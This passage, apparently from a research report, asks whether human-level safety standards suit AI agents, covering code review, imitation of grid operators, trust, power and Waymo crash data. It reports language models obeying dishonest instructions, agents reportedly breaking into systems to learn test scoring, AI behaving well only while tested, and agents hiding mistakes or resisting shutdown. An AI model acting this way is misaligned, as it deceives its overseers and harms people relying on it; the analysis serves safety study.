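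Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate was only about 50% before agents arrived and then dropped below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

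Projects may be choosing sensibly which changes to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review but only 25% of their bug fixes did, which suggests that projects sort changes by perceived risk. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than people's changes, although people merged the agents' work faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made together with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect reviewers to check newcomers' work most.

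### Copying the operator or copying the control room

How much of the institution an agent picks up from its mentor depends partly on its training data. If the company trains it on the senior operator's first drafts, it learns his mistakes at the full rate of one in 1,000. If the company instead trains it on a log of the plans that went ahead, his colleague has already removed most of the dangerous ones, and the agent may learn some of the colleague's judgement. But it won't learn a correction that depended on something outside the log, such as a phone call telling the colleague that a crew was running late.

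Deferring to the operator has a similar weakness. When the agent calls him at two in the morning and needs an answer in 30 seconds, he answers alone. His error rate of one in 100,000 applies when he has a colleague at the next desk and time to think. On the phone it is closer to one in 1,000, even before allowing for how much worse people do when a problem is strange and urgent.

The company could make the whole control room the mentor. The theorems permit this because they treat the mentor only as a policy, and a desk where two people must agree has a policy too. Any guarantee that depends on the mentor would then depend on the control room's better record. But agreement takes time. If two people need 20 minutes to agree on a plan and the line will overload in five, the agent has to choose between an unchecked answer and no answer.

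### Can a company build the same checks around an agent?

A company can also require a second signature on the agent's plans. If each check takes ten minutes, reviewing all 20,000 of the agent's decisions a year would take two full-time reviewers about 3,300 hours in total. If only one decision in 100 can do irreversible harm, checking just those would take about 33 hours a year. Planned work can also wait overnight with little disruption.

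This is a strong reply for one grid, but a fleet that makes 100 million decisions a day would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight hours a day to check the same one in 100. Somebody also has to choose which decisions to check, and some dangerous ones look harmless, as reusing an old signal did at Knight. Automatic limits can keep pace with an agent, and a limit at Knight would have needed no judgement, but they catch only the kinds of trouble that someone thought to measure.

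AI can also check people. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI system should not be called unsafe just because it spots fewer than 70% of laboratory hazards by itself. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI system that catches 70% checks the same work, misses fall from 20% to 6%, provided the two make independent errors. For a tired person on a night shift who catches half, misses fall from 50% to 15%. These figures are projections, but Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

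The argument holds up fairly well under weaker assumptions. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the pair would miss about 11.5% of hazards, still well below the 20% the person misses alone. If the errors stayed independent but the person relaxed because the AI system was watching, the pair would do worse than he did alone only if the share of hazards he caught fell from 80% to below about 33%. If he stopped looking altogether, the pair would miss 30%. Radpour calls this kind of uncritical reliance the most dangerous case.

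The software company moved some way towards that case. Human review shrank as AI reviewers spread, and He and colleagues conclude that automated review partly replaced it instead of only adding a layer. By the end, AI tools had also written about 90% of the changes, so AI reviewers were mostly checking changes written by AI. Radpour's calculations assume independence, which is a poor assumption there because different language models often make the same mistakes.

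Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through safety-critical work over decades because organisations and regulators change slowly, so institutions should have time to adapt. The software study partly supports them. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, yet output per engineer took ten months to double. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance.

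But the company's checks changed faster than its output did, and AI review overtook human review within months of the announcement. Competition can also force companies to move quickly. The New York Stock Exchange got approval for its new trading programme on 3 July 2012 and opened it on 1 August, and Knight began installing its code five days before the opening. Slow adoption will probably protect the second signature in a control room if a regulator insists on it. The software company did not keep such a requirement for every change, and by April 2026 nearly a third of its changes had no human reviewer.

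## Which reasons for trusting people fail to carry over to an AI that acts like one?

A company that leaves a senior grid operator alone overnight relies on him both to know how to run the grid safely and to want to. Estimates of human error in nuclear plants and cockpits only concern competence. But an operator could also black out a region on purpose, or knowingly take a dangerous shortcut because his manager pressured him. His thirty years without any such incident partly reflect his motives.

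The philosopher Annette Baier similarly distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. The company relies on its protective relays, but it has to trust the operator on a night when nobody checks his work.

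A utility has reasons to trust the human mentor who operates its power grid. He will have to answer for what he does, he would lose a lot if the grid failed, and he would hate to hurt anyone. These reasons don't automatically apply to an AI agent that copies his actions.

### Answering for your decisions

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify their judgements to others. This accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and wants to know how they reached the decision. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views.

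People who know the views of those they answer to tend to drift towards those views. If they learn that they must answer for a decision only after committing to it, they tend to put their effort into defending it. Accountable people can also give more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because leaving something out is harder to justify. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with professionals from several advertising agencies, found that accountability sometimes led them to stress information that suited the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

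A senior operator probably plans more carefully if he knows that an engineer will review his reasoning in the morning. If his manager only asks whether the lights stayed on, he has less reason to mention a near miss.

An AI agent has no job, licence or liberty to lose. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, count fear of personal punishment among the most powerful constraints on lawless behaviour in people, and an AI official would lack it. Developers can still make an agent justify its plans and penalise bad justifications in training. That might improve the plans, but the agent might also learn to give whatever justifications its reviewers find acceptable, as the advertising professionals did.

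### Something to lose

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought much of trust rests on self-interest. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002, quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust), he argues that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests seriously. He calls this "encapsulated interest".

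A simple game shows how it works. One player gives another £100, which turns into £400 on the way, and the second player either splits the £400 equally or keeps it all. If they play only once, a selfish player keeps everything. But suppose the first player stops giving once he has lost out, and after each round there is a chance δ of another. Always splitting is then worth

$$200 + 200\delta + 200\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{200}{1-\delta}$$

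which beats £400 if δ is above one half. Even a selfish player should share if another round is more likely than not. In laboratory games of this kind, people generally do cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again.

The senior operator has reason to be careful because he expects to work with the same crews next year and his own house is on the grid. The agent has no home that depends on the grid, and the company may replace it with a newer model in the spring. Developers could perhaps train an agent to act as if it wanted to keep its job, but it might then hide its mistakes, as an employee who fears dismissal might, or resist attempts to switch it off.

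Self-interest can't be the only reason people act honestly, though. An operator in his last week before retirement has little to gain from the company's future goodwill, but most people in that position don't start taking bribes.

### Recoiling from harm

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to simulate violent acts that they knew were harmless. The volunteers hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a fake trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a fake gun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third did nonviolent versions, such as cutting a cardboard loaf of bread.

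The researchers measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels resisted blood flow, which rises under stress. Just before the act, resistance rose by an average of 75 units in people about to do the pretend harm, 34 in people about to watch it and 29 in the harmless group. If the stress came only from imagining the victim's pain, doing and watching should have had similar effects. People therefore seem to be averse to the act itself, on top of any concern for the victim.

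The study measured stress, though, not restraint. Only one of the 108 volunteers refused to do anything at all, and the researchers lost the bodily measurements of 33 more because of faulty equipment and other problems. In a related experiment, people whose blood vessels tightened more during mental arithmetic were less willing to approve of pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the others. The correlation was modest (−0.31, among 51 people) and disappeared when participants could only answer yes or no.

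Cushman and colleagues suggest that an act may not trigger an aversion to violence if it doesn't look or feel violent, such as signing an order for torture or pressing the button that releases a bomb. Every dangerous thing the senior operator can do takes a few clicks, so his aversion to violence was probably never much of a safeguard. The company therefore loses less than it might expect when an agent takes his place, and less than a care home would lose by replacing its nurses with robots.

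### Who carries out a dishonest instruction?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI systems. In the first two studies, about 1,400 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every spot reported. Honest reports paid 35 cents, and reporting a six every time paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. In the second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

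| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without spelling out how. Delegating this way can therefore make people less honest even if the machine adds no dishonesty of its own.

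The next study tested the agents. First, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and these requests weren't significantly more common in the instructions for machines. Another 975 people then carried out the instructions, and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Language models received the same instructions. Neither the people nor the models were told whether the writer had meant the instructions for a human or a machine.

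A fourth study repeated this with a tax game. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross.

Across the two games, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the machines obeyed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%.

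The human agents were strangers recruited online, and honesty cost them money. They may have cared what the researchers thought of them, but their refusal probably came mostly from something like conscience, and little from accountability or self-interest.

Köbis and colleagues then tested three warnings, from a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. They put each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly refused to cheat after any of them. The other three kept cheating most of the time in the die game unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's message. A user who wants to cheat won't add that ban, so the company would have to add it, and it would need to know in advance which kind of cheating to ban.

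These results are a poor guide to what a current agent would do in a control room. Companies have since released newer models, the stakes were pennies, and a model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to endanger a repair crew. The models cheated less in the tax game, where the wrongdoing was more familiar and took money from a charity.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where a group must save enough together to avoid a shared loss. This may be because people had to commit to a plan in advance and couldn't change it halfway. But the paper also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of another person.

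Even if people's requests to machines are no more dishonest than their requests to each other, total dishonesty can rise because machines refuse less and are easier to ask. Suppose a company's managers ask for 100 improper shortcuts a year and its human operators agree to 40. If AI agents agree to 95% of requests and managers ask ten times as often, the agents take 950 shortcuts. The managers may also pick the agents that refuse least. In another of Köbis's studies, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

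### Can good conduct survive without the motive?

None of this would matter if an imitator always did what its mentor would do. A repair crew needs the operator to call before he turns on the power to a line, but his reasons for calling don't affect their safety on the day. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe likewise depends only on how closely the imitator's actions match a person's.

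Suppose three operators always ring the crew. The first does it because the company records the calls, the second because his brother-in-law works on the crew, and the third because he can't bear the thought of killing someone. Their logs are identical, so agents that learn from them will behave identically too. Then the recorder breaks down. The first operator stops ringing, the second carries on until his brother-in-law changes jobs, and the third never stops. The agents can't tell from the logs which of these to do.

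The agent can be more reliable than the operator it copies. If the first operator's log covers only recorded shifts and doesn't mention the recorder, the agent will probably ring the crew whether or not anyone is recording, because it has copied his best behaviour without his reason for dropping it. But if the log also covers unrecorded shifts and notes when the recorder was off, the agent may learn to skip the call when nobody can check.

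The bigger problem is situations the log doesn't cover. Suppose a new manager tells the night desk to stop ringing crews because the calls slow down repairs. The third operator would refuse, but nobody gave him that order in the years the log covers, so an agent trained on the log has to guess how to respond. If the company then trains the agent to finish repairs faster, that training will push it towards obeying, while the operator's horror of killing someone would push him to refuse.

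The delegation experiment gives some support to this worry. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which must include many people refusing to lie, yet they obeyed dishonest instructions far more often than people did. But their developers had also trained them to follow users' instructions, which could account for the whole difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refusals found in human writing can be missing from a finished product, but only weak evidence about agents that purely imitate. A better test would compare an imitator with the people it learned from, using instructions those people had never received.

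### The company still has to answer for it

Although an agent can't fear punishment, the company that runs it can. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took his complaint to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

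In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI. Another EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective software, including AI, but it covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

Liability gives companies a good reason to make agents careful, particularly about common, moderate harms, but it works less well for the largest harms. A company worth £2 billion that causes a £50 billion blackout can pay only 4% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason for caution than the harm justifies.

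Someone harmed by an AI may also have no one to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, which is hard to say of an AI system with no legal duties. They imagine a prison warden in the United States who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably cover the damages. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner can't sue it, so there are no damages for the state to cover. The medical staff aren't to blame because the AI deceived them. If the state is immune from lawsuits, as they assume, the prisoner may get nothing.

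### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their owners loyally and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it. Liability would make a henchman more careful, but partly by making it better at avoiding detection. They compare the henchman to the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a different attitude, in which people accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct.

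One proposal would give AI agents legal duties but not rights, and require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. An agent wouldn't need to hold Hart's attitude of accepting the law as a standard for its own conduct, only to behave as though it did. The proposal focuses on core criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and on high-stakes work such as government. A government department might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in such work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues for checking agents before giving them government power.

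The law-following AI proposal reflects the fact that an agent's good behaviour has to come from its design. People can't choose what other people are like, but they can refuse to deploy a badly behaved agent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility, and points to a possible analogue in Spanish law for an actor without full legal personhood.

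The technical part looks harder. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail and can't guarantee that an advanced agent will obey any particular set of constraints. The warnings in the delegation experiment also worked best when they named the exact act, so a general instruction to obey the law may do little on its own. Much of what makes a grid operator trustworthy goes beyond the law, since he may be legally free to skip a call that only company policy requires.

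### Temptations that an agent doesn't have

Some reasons for distrusting people don't carry over to an AI either, which gives it real advantages over any human operator, even an honest one. An agent has no mortgage for a briber to pay off and no career to protect by covering up a mistake. It doesn't get tired at night or freeze when an alarm goes off.

Training can give an agent temptations of its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no use for money, but they apparently broke into another company's systems to find out how a test was scored.

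The company can also test an agent's honesty far more thoroughly than the operator's. It could give a copy of the agent 30,000 dishonest instructions, and if the agent refused them all, the 3/*n* rule would put its rate of obeying such instructions below about one in 10,000. A human operator would realise after a few instructions that this was a test. The tests would have to vary who gives the order, how they word it and whether anyone seems to be watching, because a model's answer can depend on these details. An agent that recognises a test might also behave differently at work. To make tests harder to recognise, the company could mix fake dishonest orders with the real ones during ordinary shifts, and block any that the agent obeys from reaching the grid.

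## Is human judgement still safe when it comes with more power than any human has?

The senior operator has never tried to seize control of a country's electricity supply, and he couldn't have succeeded. He runs one desk on one regional grid and would need hundreds of other people to cooperate. A company that puts copies of his judgement in charge of a thousand grids has to guess how he would behave with far more power than he has ever had.

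The worry is at least as old as Plato. The textbook chapter *Why Be Moral?* includes the passage of his *Republic* about Gyges, a shepherd who uses a ring that makes him invisible to kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon uses the story to argue that nobody would stay just with such a ring. He says he doesn't hold this view himself and wants Socrates to refute it, which Socrates spends much of the rest of the book trying to do.

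An online comment that appears on Issawiki's *Human safety problem* applies the same thought to AI. The commenter suggests that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and that their friendliness often breaks down once they have much more power. If so, an AI that copied typical human friendliness perfectly would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it.

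### Disasters that are too complicated to cause

Cohen and Hutter point out in their 2020 paper that people may trust a mentor not to cause certain disasters by accident because those disasters are so complex. Suppose that blacking out a whole continent takes 40 switching actions in the right order, and an operator has ten plausible actions to choose from at each step. His chance of doing it by accident is one in 10⁴⁰, whatever his character. An agent that searches for plans could find the sequence, and would have a reason to use it if the blackout served its goal.

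The chance that a decision ends in disaster is the chance that a disastrous option is available, multiplied by the chance that the decision-maker takes it. Suppose the operator has such an option once in 10 million decisions and would take it 1% of the time, through bad judgement or temptation. He then causes a disaster once in a billion decisions. An agent with exactly his judgement that has such an option once in 1,000 decisions causes one every 100,000 decisions, which is 10,000 times as often. His record would almost certainly not have revealed this danger, because there is a 99.4% chance that he never had such an option in a career of 60,000 decisions.

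Designers can't easily keep this protection, because they usually want an agent that can do more than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect even a very pessimistic agent to do modestly better than people, since people very often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real. Their agent has a substitute for incapacity, because Theorem 11 holds however capable the agent is, but an agent that only has to match its mentor's results has none.

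### A test that nobody can run

In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky calls a related difficulty the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's Lear leaves his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him while he was deciding, and once they have power, they show their contempt for him. Developers are in Lear's position when they test an AI system, because they can still modify it or shut it down. Later, many such systems could be working with little supervision, and together they might be able to take that control away permanently.

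Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company had programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the cheating partly by testing the cars on the road. Nobody can safely do the equivalent with an AI, because that would mean giving it a real opportunity to overpower people.

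Karnofsky is mainly concerned about an AI that behaves well in order to pass the test. A mentor poses a slightly different problem, because he may honestly believe that power wouldn't change him and be wrong. A company could increase his authority gradually, from one grid to five and then to twenty, and watch what he does. That would be useful evidence of how he would behave with forty grids, but much weaker evidence of how he would behave if nobody could remove him, since at every earlier stage he knew he could be removed.

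### Power can change what the mentor wants

Dai wrote in 2018 about two ways AI could damage the human values meant to guide it. An AI that sincerely tries to help might give people so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development can't keep up. It might also find options that some part of human motivation can't resist, as video games and social media already do to a lesser extent, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

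An agent that only looks for plans its mentor likes can still lead him to approve a terrible one. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is terrible but appeals to him more than any good plan does. If the agent shows him one plan at random, there is a 0.1% chance that it is one of these. If the agent considers 5,000 random plans and shows him the one he would like best, the chance is over 99%. His judgement is the same in both cases, but the agent's search finds the plans he misjudges.

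The other danger is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else or nobody. Dai thinks attackers have the advantage because they can easily measure whether a person has adopted the views they wanted, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion. Cutting the mentor off from outside contact would protect him, but it would stop him from learning when he is wrong.

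Some researchers who discussed this with Dai agreed that the problem was plausible but thought it could wait until later, when better AI might help solve it. That is reasonable if the AI of that time is trustworthy and people still want the right things from it, but Dai worries that they might not.

### Does power really corrupt?

Psychologists have tried to test this in the laboratory, but some of their best-known results haven't held up. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010 that holding an expansive "power pose" for two minutes made people more willing to gamble. Of their 42 volunteers, 86% of those in powerful poses took a bet, compared with 60% of those in submissive ones. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015, the poses made people feel more powerful but didn't make them take more risks. Carney later said she no longer believed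 in the effect.

In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. They asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. About a third of those who had just recalled having power over someone drew it so that it looked backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of those who had recalled someone having power over them. A replication at about 20 sites, part of the Many Labs 3 project, found almost no difference between the two groups.

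These experiments only made people feel powerful for a few minutes, so their failure says little about actual power. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) came closer by letting volunteers decide how much money they and their followers received. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. People who scored higher on honesty started out behaving better, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This seems to me

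## What has the human yardstick achieved in automated driving?

In driving, "as safe as a human" has become law, while in most other fields it is only a claim that companies make about their AI. Enough driverless cars are now on the road to compare them with human drivers.

### Which human does the law mean?

Britain's standard, the "careful and competent" driver, is older than driverless cars. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the legal benchmark for human drivers, and someone whose driving falls far below it commits the crime of dangerous driving.

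The Law Commissions, the government's law reform advisers, considered three possible safety standards for automated vehicles. A vehicle could be required to drive as safely as a competent and careful driver, as safely as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or more safely than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

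The choice of human benchmark matters because a minority of drivers cause a large share of crashes. Suppose drunk, tired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash eight times as often per mile as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.7 times the careful drivers' rate, so a car that crashes 20% less often than average would still crash 36% more often than a careful driver.

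*Automated vehicles*, the British government's consultation paper, proposes a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, although the law would allow a higher one. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that might save lives. It also rejects a numerical target, because small early fleets can't produce enough data to test one. The Dutch vehicle authority describes the careful driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

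The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. An automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and its manufacturer must also show that it poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must pass audits of their safety management, monitor their cars after launch, and fit them with data recorders, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According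 to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system can't rely on learning that modifies it in real time, and Canada must pass its own regulations before the rules bind anyone there.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles mentions an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, drawn from existing accident data. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. The US rate is roughly three times as high, at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

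US federal rules have mostly concerned a vehicle's equipment, while states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. The federal regulator can require a recall if a car has a safety defect, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. It doesn't require them to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most companies.

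### How do driverless cars compare with people?

Waymo publishes its mileage and has the largest body of evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The cars were not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

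According to Waymo's own safety page, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Crashes with any injury were 82% below the human benchmark, and crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% below it. That works out to about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. It is a preprint that hasn't yet passed peer review. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave many crashes unreported, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met this standard, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless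 cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for people (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The two sources disagree widely about how often people crash. These are their figures for crashes with injuries per million miles:

| Place | Humans, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo cars, Teoh and colleagues | Humans, Waymo's page | Waymo cars, Waymo's page |
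| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| All cities studied | 1.49 | 0.28 | 3.77 | 0.67 |

Waymo's page gives San Francisco's human drivers a crash rate five times as high as Teoh and colleagues do. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes reported to the police and include Oakland and other surrounding areas. The two sources also cover different periods. Overall, though, they find almost the same reduction in crashes compared with human drivers, at 81% and 82%. This agreement is reassuring because their methods are so different.

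Both compare Waymo with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers. If the invented figures above were right, an 82% reduction compared with the average driver would be about 70% compared with a careful one. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. In 2022, Waymo's researchers reported simulating an attentive driver in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes. The simulated driver would have avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system 75%, a much smaller advantage than the one over real drivers.

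Some of the remaining benefit comes from cars driving empty. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes the car was empty, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was on board. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the Waymo page shows 82% fewer crashes that set one off, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

Other limits are harder to overcome. Both comparisons leave out motorways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, but without its mileage nobody can say whether that was a good record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have. This method doesn't need mileage, so it can cover every company, but it doesn't measure how often crashes happen.

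### Deaths are too rare to count

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. Human drivers in the US were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. To show that it was 20% safer than people, it would need about 11 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 500 years.

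Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the lower figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so cars exactly as dangerous as people would have had a one in three chance of having none. If the human rate held for all 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes, and a fleet no safer than people would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

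The data on serious injuries are much better evidence, and a car that rarely injures anyone badly probably rarely kills anyone. But a fleet could avoid ordinary crashes and still have a flaw that rarely causes a crash but is usually fatal when it does, and it would take billions of miles to rule that out from the driving record alone.

### Is it wrong to wait for nearly perfect cars?

The strongest argument for the human yardstick is that people die while regulators wait for safer cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared two policies across hundreds of possible futures. One allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

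Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and cars that prevent 90% of deaths will be ready in 15 years whether or not weaker ones are deployed first. If cars that prevent 10% of deaths took over all driving today, they would save 4,000 lives a year, or 60,000 before the better cars arrived. Real fleets couldn't grow that fast, but a slower rollout would still save some of those lives.

But the effect on road deaths depends on which drivers the cars replace. With the invented figures for careful and careless drivers, a car 10% safer than the average driver is still 53% more likely to crash than a careful one. Such a car would save lives by taking home people who would otherwise drive drunk, but would cause more deaths if it replaced sober taxi drivers.

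The number of lives saved also depends on how the public reacts to a bad crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say these two crashes reduced public confidence and shut down both programmes. In the example with 40,000 deaths, a backlash that kept the better cars off the road for more than 20 months would cancel out all 60,000 lives saved.

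So a stricter standard could bring safe cars sooner if it makes people more willing to accept them. *Automated vehicles* cites a survey by DG Cities, a British urban innovation company, which found that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. In workshops for the same government, people moderately supported the "careful and competent driver" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average.

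Other surveys have found higher demands. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people in China would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced part of the demand for extra safety to drivers' belief that they are better than average, which makes a car that only beats the average driver seem like a step down. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, which would meet the demand found in the Chinese study if deaths fell by as much.

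Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* reproduces his statement. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that people should judge the cars on millions of miles of data, not on "a single viral video".

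### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), thinks a good average safety record is necessary but not nearly enough to make automated driving safe.

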